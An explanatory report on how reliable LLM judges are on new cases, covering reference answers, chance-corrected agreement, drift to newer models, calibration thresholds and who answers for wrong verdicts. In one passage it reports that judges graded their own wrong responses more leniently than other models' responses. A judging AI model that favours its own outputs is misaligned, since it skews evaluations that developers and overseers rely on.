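# Automated judges and new cases: how reliable their verdicts are, and who answers for them

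## How an automated judge reaches a verdict, and what makes a case new

An automated judge is a computer system that issues a verdict, which may be a score, grade, ranking or decision, on a piece of work, a person or a claim. Lenders use automated judges to score borrowers, schools to mark essays, and employers to sort applications. Since 2023, AI developers have also used them on a very large scale to grade the output of other AI systems. Many newer ones are LLM judges, which run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text. A designer then prompts the model or trains it further to evaluate.

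Designers build or check most automated judges using reference data, which consists of cases that people have already decided, such as marked essays, solved problems, and repaid and unrepaid loans. When a case eventually arrives that the data does not cover, the judge will usually issue a verdict anyway. People then need to know how reliable that verdict is and who answers for it if it is wrong.

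### What goes in and what comes out

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C). The input x is the item being judged, and C is everything the designer or user supplies with it, including a rubric (written criteria for giving credit) and perhaps a reference answer or sample judgements. The output ŷ is a score, a preference or a written critique. Apart from x and C, the basic judge has only what the model learned in training. Some newer judges can also search for documents, open files or run code, and add the results to the evidence before reaching a verdict.

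*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, and then asks for three ways this affects daily life. One model, LLaMA-13B, repeats itself about the money supply. Another, Vicuna-13B, writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The two conversations are x, and C is little more than the instruction to decide which assistant did better. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, writes a short critique in which it faults LLaMA's answer as repetitive and prefers Vicuna's, which it calls "relevant and accurate".

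The judge's preference is reasonable, but it was wrong to call Vicuna's answer "accurate". In that answer, the bond purchases push mortgage and credit-card rates up, but central-bank buying raises bond prices and so tends to push rates down. A one-line reference answer in C would have given the judge something to check this claim against.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much such a line can help. On ten maths questions, each run with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, that fell to 6. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then put that solution into the prompt as a reference answer, it fell to 3. GPT-4 could do at least some of these problems on its own; the wrong answers in front of it threw it off. (A reference answer helps only if it is right,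 of course, and some of MT-Bench's were not.)

### One answer or two, prompted or trained

An LLM judge can score a single answer or choose between two. In a typical single-scoring prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge is told to write out its reasoning, then rate the response with an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. With the pairwise prompt, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. The task often determines the format. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), each student's solution needs its own mark, so the judge scores it alone against a rubric and a reference answer, giving partial credit for partly valid reasoning.

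Comparing answers in pairs quickly becomes impractical, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so six models make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. It is also prone to position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Their remedy was to run every comparison twice and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

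Single scores have a different weakness: they are coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a judge's scores to pick the best of four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Overall, the scores correlated moderately (0.47) with the reference labels, but much of that came from differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Picking by score captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised that figure from 21% to 61%.

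Judges can also be divided into prompted and trained. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes them by where their criteria come from. A prompted judge gets its criteria from the prompt, so the same model can grade both poems and tax advice, though its verdicts may change with the prompt's wording. A reward model, the most common kind of trained judge, gets its criteria from its training data and usually outputs a number with no explanation. Some judges combine features of both. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small open model, Qwen3-8B, that is trained separately for each of six yes/no criteria but still writes a rationale before its verdict.

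Whether a judge is prompted or trained matters for responsibility. If a prompted judge applies a bad standard, there is a fair chance the sentence that caused it is in the prompt, where anyone with access can read it. A trained judge's standard is spread over thousands of labelled examples, and the people who labelled them set it, perhaps without meaning to.

### Why LLM judges spread

Before 2023, developers who wanted automatic grading mostly used programs that measured how much an output overlapped with a reference answer. This works tolerably for translation but badly for a travel blog post, which can be written well in many different ways. Human graders could judge blog posts, but they were slow and expensive.

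Zheng and colleagues found evidence that an LLM could stand in for human judges. Their MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. In comparisons where both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models. The finding that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other, became the standard argument for LLM judges. Developers now use LLM verdicts to rank models, to supply the reward signal in training and to filter training data.

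The result is real but narrower than the 85% figure suggests. That figure excludes ties and verdicts that flipped when the order changed, which left only 859 of 1,343 votes. With everything counted, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Because the test measured agreement with human preferences, a judge that shares its graders' blind spots does well on it. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's reasoning. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. That may mean GPT-4 was often right, but it may also mean that it writes persuasively, as it did about the Federal Reserve.

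### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement has a further problem, which is that two judges can agree a good deal by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose a judge and an expert each mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect, and the results look like this:

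| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: correct | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had marked 70 answers "correct" at random, both would have marked a given answer "correct" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and "incorrect" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

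If each instead marks 90 answers correct and they still agree on 80, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to about −0.11. Raw agreement is still 80%, but that is slightly less than expected from a judge that picked 90 answers at random to mark correct.

The same correction can be tried, roughly, on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues put random agreement at 50% without ties and 33% with them, which turns GPT-4's 85% into about 0.70 and its 66% into about 0.49. (These are not strictly kappas, which would use each judge's own voting rates.)

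Kappa describes the sample it was calculated from. Likewise, the statistical guarantees that designers sometimes attach to a judge hold only to the extent that later cases resemble the earlier ones.

### Three kinds of new case

A case can fall outside the reference data in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the answer exists but the judge does not have it. You et al. mention drug dosages, for example. Current prescribing information settles whether a stated dose is right, but if that information is missing from both the prompt and the model, the verdict rests on the model's prior leanings. A fairly simple remedy is to supply the reference answer or give the judge a way to look it up.

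Other cases are unlike anything in the reference data, even if a competent person could decide them without much trouble. According to a post on the Blog of the APA (2023), run by the American Philosophical Association, a decision system can process only the kinds of data its builders equipped it to receive. For example, a loan-scoring program can't take an odd but relevant fact into account if it has no field for it, though a loan officer could. An LLM judge accepts any text, so this limit affects it less, but You et al. warn that it may still penalise "novel yet valid approaches" that its training never covered. Looking things up may not help either, since there may be no entry to find. A person has to decide the case before it can be added to the reference data.

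Other cases have no settled answer, either because nobody has yet proved or refuted the claim or because qualified people reach different conclusions from the same facts. Even in MT-Bench, when two people each picked a winner, they disagreed 19% of the time. Nobody can write an agreed reference answer for an unsettled case, and a kappa computed against one expert measures only the judge's agreement with that expert.

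A case can move between these groups. Once someone proves a conjecture, its answer exists, but a judge may not have it until someone updates the data.

The three are hard to tell apart from the verdict alone, because its format is always the same. If the prompt requires an integer from 1 to 10, the judge can't answer "cannot tell". A designer can add that option, and can also add escalation, which passes a case to a person, usually when the judge's confidence is low. Escalation works for new cases only if the judge is less confident about them.

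### Who answers for the verdict

Any verdict involves four parties. The data curator collects, labels or maintains the reference data. The designer builds the judge and sets its instructions, thresholds and escalation rules. The deployer is the organisation that acts on the verdicts. The affected party bears the consequences, usually because the verdict is about them. One company may fill several of these roles.

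"Responsible" can mean at least three things here: having to explain a verdict, having to pay for any harm it causes, and having the power to correct it. These responsibilities can easily fall to different people. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a human resources employee who rates job applicants with software that scans their CVs. She was poorly trained, has little time, is expected by management to use the tool, and does not realise that it is unsuited to the post she is filling. She must explain a rejection, but even a truthful explanation from her would be inadequate because she does not know how the software ranked the applicants. The power to correct the verdict lies mostly with her managers, who control training and deadlines, and with whoever built the software. Loi and Spielkamp argue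 that if the rejected candidate can demand answers only from her, the public has accountability in form but not in substance. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a society may hold a party accountable because it can afford to pay, even when someone else caused the harm.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of that paper, brought the problem of many hands into the ethics of computing in 1996. When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to tell who is at fault for a failure. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes, any one of which might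 have been harmless without the others. Machine learning adds more contributors. Cooper and colleagues trace a chain from the people who choose the dataset to those who select, test, deploy and monitor the model. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, which is itself the work of many people.

In the problem of many hands, the responsible person is hard to find. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made the stronger claim that sometimes there is no such person. He argued that we hold people responsible for what they can control. An operating manual passes control of a machine from manufacturer to operator by specifying how the machine will behave. A machine that rewrites its own rules while running has no such manual, so neither party has enough control to deserve the blame. One of his examples is effectively an automated judge, a program that looks for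 lung cancer cells in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its makers tuned it to avoid missing cancers, which meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who is diagnosed with cancer is harmed, but Matthias thinks the programmer, who did the best that could be done, cannot justly be held responsible for it.

This may not fully apply to today's automated judges, since many of them do not keep learning while in use. But Matthias also remarks that nobody can inspect a neural network and see what information it lacks. That applies directly to these judges, and a designer often cannot list the cases for which a judge is unprepared.

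Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies that Matthias treats two decisions as one. Deciding to use a machine that nobody fully understands is separate from deciding that nobody answers for what it does, and the technology does not require the second decision. Strict liability already makes people pay for outcomes they could not control, and I find no answer to this in Matthias's argument as far as payment goes.

 

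The reply is weaker on explanation, because a law can order a company to compensate a patient but cannot make an opaque verdict understandable. Danaher instead argues, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

People may also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines cited human error. The operators had shut off pumps they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had let a known fault in the pipes persist for weeks. Elish does not think operators always take the blame.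 In the Therac-25 case, months of inquiry came before the publicity, and the manufacturer was blamed.

The person most exposed to blame for an automated judge's verdicts is probably the reviewer who receives the escalated cases. If escalation works, those are the new and difficult ones, and the reviewer's name goes on the decision even if the designer chose the threshold and the deployer allowed two minutes per file. The people being judged are exposed too. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that automatic explanations can make these people seem to have had control that they never had. An applicant who learns which line of a CV lowered the score can look like someone who should have fixed it, even if the line was true.

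## Finance questions the judge cannot answer itself

In Zheng and colleagues' maths test, GPT-4 graded best when it had its own solution as the reference answer. But if the judge can't solve the problem, it grades against its own mistake. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured how much this matters in *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026). Most of their questions come from business and finance, where an answer with the wrong number is wrong, however well written.

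### The questions and the markers

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 80 two-part conversations (160 questions), with a fully reasoned reference answer to each question. In one conversation, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end, and the question is how the lease affects her 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of that, so she also records $4,875 as owed. If a model reported an expense of $3,000, its answer would look fine to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

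Writing, cleaning up and checking each question and answer took about an hour.

Another 40 questions came from the maths and reasoning categories of MT-Bench, for which GPT-4 had written the reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these reference answers were faulty, with either a wrong result or a right result reached by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 lost a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that the triangle doesn't exist, but its area is 3. The researchers corrected the faulty references before going on.

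Six models, from Google's small Gemma 2 2B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", with instructions to mark it "incorrect" if it contained any error. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, and no other model got more than 52%.

Five of the six models then acted as judges; Gemma was left out because it couldn't keep to the required format. In one task the judge marked a single response, and in the other it picked the better of two responses, only one of which was correct. The prompt included either no reference answer, the judge's own answer, or an expert's answer. For the MT-Bench questions, the expert's answer was the researchers' corrected version. Each verdict was the majority of five attempts, and the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders.

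### Splitting the results by what the judge knew

The judges had already taken the same test as candidates, and people had marked their answers. So for every question the researchers knew whether the judge could answer it, and they could calculate its agreement with the experts separately for the questions it had got right and the questions it had got wrong. These are GPT-4o's results when it chose between two responses:

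| | No reference | Its own answer | An expert's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kappa, questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Kappa, questions it had got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| F1, questions it had answered correctly | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| F1, questions it had got wrong | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| F1, all questions | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

(F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that, unlike kappa, makes no correction for chance. The paper reports it for the whole set as well as for the two parts.)

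Without a reference answer, GPT-4o agreed well with the experts on questions it could answer and poorly on those it couldn't. Giving it an expert's answer closed most of that gap. Giving it its own answer seems to have reduced agreement on the questions it had got wrong, presumably because it favoured whichever response shared its mistake. The drop from 0.30 to 0.16 is not much larger than the margins of error (0.09 and 0.08). But none of the other four judges agreed better with the experts on such pairs, as measured by kappa, when given its own answer either.

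As the last column shows, giving the judge an expert's answer raised kappa to 0.83 on the same pairs, so a judge with the right information could usually tell the correct response from the incorrect one. This counts against the possibility that the questions GPT-4o missed were just harder to grade, whatever the judge knew. The gap is also not a side effect of how kappa treats unbalanced samples, because every pair contained one correct response and one incorrect one.

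When GPT-4o wrote its own reference answers, overall F1 (the bottom row) rose from 0.82 to 0.86, but F1 on the questions it had missed fell from 0.62 to 0.54. A designer who saw only the bottom row would miss the fall because, judging from the figures, roughly four in five pairs came from questions GPT-4o could answer. If the split had been half and half, overall F1 would have been about 0.74 with its own answers and 0.75 without them. The split depends on who chose the questions, and anyone comparing the newest models has reason to choose hard ones.

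Having experts answer the questions also helped more than using a bigger model. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, reached an F1 of 0.85 with the experts' answers in its prompt, slightly above GPT-4o's score without them.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge deserves confidence only if it can already answer the question or has a correct reference answer. That is hard to apply to a question a customer has just typed, because nobody has written a reference answer and only somebody who knows the answer can check whether the judge knows it too. Taking several votes doesn't solve the problem, since all of these figures already come from majorities of five votes.

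### What a wrong reference answer does

The researchers also made wrong reference answers by editing good ones to change the conclusion but keep the style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across all five judges was 0.69 with the experts' answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong answers. A reference answer taken from an unrelated question gave 0.50, so a subtly wrong reference did much more harm than an irrelevant one.

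Part of that harm comes from the judge following its instructions. The prompt said that the reference answer "is always correct", and a judge that took this literally would have to fail nearly every correct response when the reference was wrong. GPT-4o didn't always take it literally. One doctored reference swapped the definitions of an annuity (an insurance product that pays an income) and an IRA (an American retirement account). GPT-4o pointed out the confusion and passed the response anyway.

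The human markers had the same reference answers. Their guidelines required them to note any error they found in a reference but to grade as if it were right. So when a judge given an expert's answer reaches a kappa of 0.92, some of its agreement with the markers comes from comparing the response with the same text, and if that text were wrong, both would probably be wrong. The analysts checked each other's answers, which makes this less likely, but small errors got through. One published reference answer gives the ratio of a $183,160,000 slice of debt to property worth $550,750,000 as 33.24%, but the correct figure is 33.26%. The difference doesn't matter here because both round to 33%.

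Reference answers don't have to be written from scratch. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed they were correct, gave a kappa of 0.61 as references, fairly close to the experts' 0.69. Checking still takes someone who knows the subject, though it presumably takes less than an hour. A known drawback is that the judges were more lenient towards their own wrong responses than towards other models', especially when the reference was also their own.

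### The responses nobody could agree on

The three markers were unanimous on 54% of the responses, and one of them dissented on about a third. On the remaining 14%, they either reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure. Krumdick and colleagues left these responses out, which removed 152 of the 960 finance responses (16%) and 12 of the 240 maths responses (5%).

Leaving them out is reasonable for this experiment, since there is no verdict to compare the judge's with. But the researchers had already removed ambiguous draft questions, so this was the second filter against disagreement. The remaining questions test one kind of new case, where a right answer exists and the judge doesn't have it, so they can't show what a judge does when competent people disagree.

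Some of the disputed responses were probably incomplete rather than wrong. The guidelines asked markers to make a judgement call when a response agreed with the reference but lacked some of its detail, which is common in financial advice. A deployer can't set such cases aside, so it would be useful to know whether a judge's votes are less consistent on them. Each judge voted five times on every item it graded, so a researcher could compare how often its votes split on disputed and agreed responses. If they split no more often on the disputed ones, an escalation rule based on split votes would pass few of the hard cases to a person.

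### When the judge disagrees with the reference

GPT-4o and the other judges in *No Free Labels* are now old, so it is unclear how much of its findings apply to newer judges.

GPT-4o was right about the facts when it overruled the doctored reference on annuities. But a judge may also overrule a reference it ought to follow, since facts change after a model's training ends and the person who wrote the reference may have information the model lacks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced each reference answer in four public question sets with a different one, then asked thirteen judges only whether a response matched the reference in the prompt. Half the responses matched it.

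On a set of science questions, GPT-4o was right 98.5% of the time with the original references and 49.8% with randomly replaced ones, which is what guessing would give. It typically erred by rejecting a response that plainly matched the replaced reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was the answer the judge had given earlier, so the judges could match responses to references but went wrong when a reference conflicted with their own answer. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

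Lee and colleagues say that more capable judges also have this problem. Their results support this for larger models but much less for newer ones. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the sets. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while a version of it trained to reason at length lost 13.8. Many of the random replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's loss on the science questions was still large, at 22 points.

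A deployer may not always want a judge to follow the reference. A judge that follows it as closely as GPT-5 did would probably fail a response that gave the triangle an area of 3. One that relies on its own knowledge might pass that response but fail a correct answer based on an accounting rule that changed last year. Designers could avoid some of these errors by letting the judge report a conflict between the reference and its own knowledge. The human markers in *No Free Labels* had a box for notes about suspected errors, but the judges' prompt asked only for a final verdict of correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's objection to the annuity reference was in its explanation, so someone would have had to read the explanation to find it.

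### Newer judges without a reference

Judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found this in the judges they tested in three languages, in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding reference information flipped up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally brought the judges closer to human verdicts on a sample that people had also marked. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend that anyone planning to use a judge without references first test it on a sample that has them.

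*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports something similar for numerical scores, which bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good on their own. Omissions are also easy to miss. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a model predicted someone's credit score as 700 to 750 in a single flat sentence with no warning. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had instructions to look for missing warnings but failed to notice their absence in replies like this.

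The best evidence on a current judge comes from a study of questions about solar cells. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions whose answers they could compute from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a whole class of cells, which no model is likely to know from memory. Six AI systems answered each question, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the 4,530 answers. Its kappa was 0.982 with the computed answer in the prompt and 0.557 without it. Giving it up to eight relevant passages from the scientific literature instead raised kappa only to 0.576, since eight passages are too few to determine a median over hundreds of papers.

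So a much stronger judge still depends heavily on the reference, at least for questions like these. Without one, Opus 5.5 was too strict as well as too generous, rejecting 31% of the right answers and accepting 11% of the wrong ones. The exception was a system that queried the database directly, where Opus 5.5 accepted 47% of the wrong answers. These were precise figures from real calculations with small mistakes, such as taking a mean where the question asked for a median.

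A judge's errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. With the passages in the prompt, Opus 5.5 put the overall accuracy of the six systems at 20.8%, close to the true figure of 20.4%, even though it had rejected roughly 310 right answers and accepted roughly 320 wrong ones. Anyone who checked the judge by comparing averages would have thought it nearly perfect. A finance question that needs a figure from hundreds of company filings is much like the questions in this study, though the study did not include one.

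Smaller judges did far worse. Without a reference, two open models that run on a single consumer graphics card both gave first place to the system that had no access to the literature, though it was right 4% of the time.

### Questions with many acceptable answers

All the tests so far use questions with one right answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared such questions with a task that has many. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge catches and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so that 0.5 is chance. On short factual questions, a reference answer raised it from 0.645 to 0.919. (Some of that is easy credit, because a correct response to such a question more or less repeats the reference.)

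The other task was to find errors in summaries of news articles. Given the article, the judge scored 0.769. When the researchers added a good summary written by a person, the score fell to 0.618. The judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences as errors, up from 31%, apparently because it treated anything the human summary left out as unsupported. This result comes from one collection of summaries and one judge, so it may not hold as widely as the finding that references help on factual questions. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same fault in short-answer grading, where judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers the references omit. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all use the same incomplete references.

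Abigail's lease has one correct accounting treatment under the rule in the question. Whether she should have leased the telephones at all is less clear-cut, and it would be risky to grade responses against a single expert's recommendation. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) covers questions of this second kind. For the study, 47 people with business experience in Europe wrote 413 decision problems from cases they had worked on. Each problem came with a checklist of five to ten things a good response should do, instead of a model answer. Two experts graded every response from six AI models against the checklist and a general rubric, then ranked the responses. This took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek v4-Pro, a Chinese model, also graded and ranked the responses, as the automated judge.

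The experts often disagreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and gives 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Tau was 0.34 between two experts' direct rankings of the same responses, 0.47 between the judge and an individual expert, and 0.54 between the judge and the experts' average. This repeats, on much harder material, the earlier finding that an LLM judge agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other.

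Arnal and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The judge exaggerated the differences between models. On the five-point rubric, the experts' averages ran from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Claude Fable 5, and the judge's from 2.72 to 4.54. The researchers think this wider spread produced the higher correlation. That can't be the full explanation, because tau depends only on order, and stretching the scores doesn't change their order. It seems likelier that the judge followed the general order of the six models more closely, while individual experts had their own views about particular responses. The judge's averages ranked the six models in the same order as the experts' averages.

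So the judge would be adequate for deciding which model to buy but poor for deciding whether a given response is good enough to act on. The checklist results also suggest this, since the judge scored all six models lower than the experts did, by about 1 point out of 100 for Fable 5 and about 11 for Mistral Large. A company with a pass mark would reject more of the weaker models' work if it used the judge instead of its own staff. The study used only one judge, and another might be harsher or more lenient.

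### Whose verdict it is

In *No Free Labels*, changing only the reference answer raised one judge's kappa on the same set of pairs from 0.16 to 0.83. So on questions the judge can't answer, whoever wrote the reference (the data curator, in this report's terms) is responsible for most of the verdict. Results still normally appear under the judge's name, as a score "according to GPT-4o".

A report of a score should include the judge's name. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company finance tasks, had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same responses. The two judges differed significantly in 18 comparisons, and GPT-5.2 was stricter in 14 of them, so a score from one can't be compared with a score from the other without correction. But in *No Free Labels*, the reference answers mattered more than the choice of judge. A fuller report would also say who wrote the reference answers,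 who checked them and in what share of cases the markers could not agree.

In EuroExec the curators had even more influence. The experts who wrote the problems had to keep rewriting the question, the checklist or both until an AI model's answers met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, as graded by another AI model. This took about 30 attempts. The same experts then wrote ideal answers for 33 of the problems, which passed 92% of the time, against 57% for the best model on the full set. The experts' lead is probably real, since the graders, who did not know which answers were human, also ranked the human answer first in 74% of cases. But part of the gap exists because the experts were tested on checklists they had written themselves, and the models on problems revised until a model did badly.

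The curator is only partly responsible. The nine finance analysts wrote and checked answers as part of their ordinary jobs. The designers told the judge that those answers were always correct, gave it no way to flag a doubt and removed the disputed cases. A deployer makes a separate mistake by choosing a judge for its average score when the deployer's questions are harder than the ones used to calculate that average. The deployer could have avoided this mistake by checking the designers' published breakdown.

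The verdict usually affects the developer of the model under test, and what that developer can do about it depends on access to the references. Krumdick and colleagues released their questions and answers, so anyone can redo the division that should have come to 33.26%. Han and colleagues have not released theirs, and the licences on the scientific papers they used rule out sharing the source passages. However, if answers are published, developers may end up training new models on them, and the test then measures memory.

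If a developer's model had said that the triangle has an area of 3 and a judge had marked it wrong, the judge could have explained clearly and accurately that the response contradicted the reference answer, in which the three points lie on a line. This explanation would not have helped the developer much, because only the people who maintained the reference answers could have corrected the verdict, and the score did not include their names.

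## Judges checked on a sample and then used on newer cases

Krumdick and colleagues had people mark all 1,200 responses in their study, so they could check every verdict. Most deployers can't afford that, so they usually have people label a few hundred cases, compare the judge's verdicts with those labels and, if the two agree well enough, let the judge decide the rest alone. The rest soon includes cases that couldn't have been in the sample, such as answers from a model released six months later.

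The comparison is evidence about one judge and one source of cases. If either changes, the evidence may still be useful, but how useful depends on the size of the change.

### Newer answers and new questions

A judge trained on the answers of current models will later have to grade the answers of better ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), using nine open models and 40,000 Olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. The four weaker models, which got 17% to 26% of their attempts right, represented current models, and the other five, which got 42% to 50% right, represented future ones. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer by the same model, so a judge couldn't find the right one by recognising a better model's style.

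The researchers trained three open models as judges, once on 70,000 pairs of weak models' answers and once on 70,000 pairs of strong models' answers, and repeated this with three training methods. A judge had to pick the right answer in both orders to score, so tossing a coin would earn 25%. These are the scores of the most accurate judge, a version of Mistral 24B:

| Test items | Judge trained on weak models' answers | Judge trained on strong models' answers |
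| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak models' answers, new questions | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| Strong models' answers, new questions | 65.2% | 71.1% |
| Weak models' answers, questions used in training | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Strong models' answers, questions used in training | 71.9% | 81.3% |

On new questions, the judge trained on weak models' answers was 6.2 points less accurate on strong models' answers than on weak ones. All nine combinations of judge and training method lost at least 0.9 points. Training doesn't explain all of the loss, because the same three models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on strong models' answers when prompted without any training, probably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. A check on older models' answers would therefore have overstated even a prompted judge's accuracy on newer ones.

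A fairer test of whether a judge is out of date compares different judges on the same answers. On strong models' answers, judges trained on such answers always beat judges trained on weak models' answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On weak models' answers, the judges trained on strong models' answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than those trained on weak ones. A designer who retrains a judge for newer models therefore loses little on older ones.

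Giving the old judge one more round of training on strong models' answers would take less computation than retraining from scratch. In Singh and colleagues' table of scores, the extra round recovered a sixth of the gain from retraining for one judge, none for a second, and about half for a third. These scores don't support their claim that, for the first two judges, retraining from scratch has almost no advantage over the extra round.

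New questions reduced accuracy more than new models did. The judge in the right-hand column scored 81.3% on fresh answers to questions from its training set, but 71.1% on questions it had never seen. Accuracy fell in 17 of 18 such comparisons, even though the unseen questions came from the same collection as the others and so were only mildly new. Testing a judge on fresh answers to old questions will therefore overstate its accuracy on new questions.

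How much a judge's performance drops on newer cases depends on the subject. On multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, where knowledge matters more than long reasoning, the judges' scores fell by only 0.1 to 1.8 points when they were given strong models' answers to judge.

### A confidence threshold and its guarantee

Escalating cases to a person or a stronger judge might catch the ones a judge is likely to get wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to choose the confidence cut-off for escalation so that the verdicts the judge keeps come with a statistical guarantee.

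Suppose the designer wants the judge to agree with people on at least 90% of the verdicts it keeps. People first label a calibration set, which had 500 cases in most of Jung and colleagues' tests. The designer starts with a very high confidence threshold, counts how often the kept verdicts differ from the human labels, and calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. If this upper limit is below 10%, the designer lowers the threshold a little and repeats the test. When a threshold fails, the designer uses the last one that passed.

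For example, if the judge keeps 300 of the 500 cases and disagrees with people on 20 (6.7%), the upper limit is about 9%, and the threshold passes. With 25 disagreements (8.3%), the limit is about 11%, and the threshold fails even though the observed rate is under 10%. Jung and colleagues split a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons at random 1,000 times. Each time, they set the thresholds on one part and tested them on the other, with a target of 85% agreement. They met the target in 91% of the splits when they included this margin between the observed rate and the upper limit, while GPT-4 without the margin met it in 54%.

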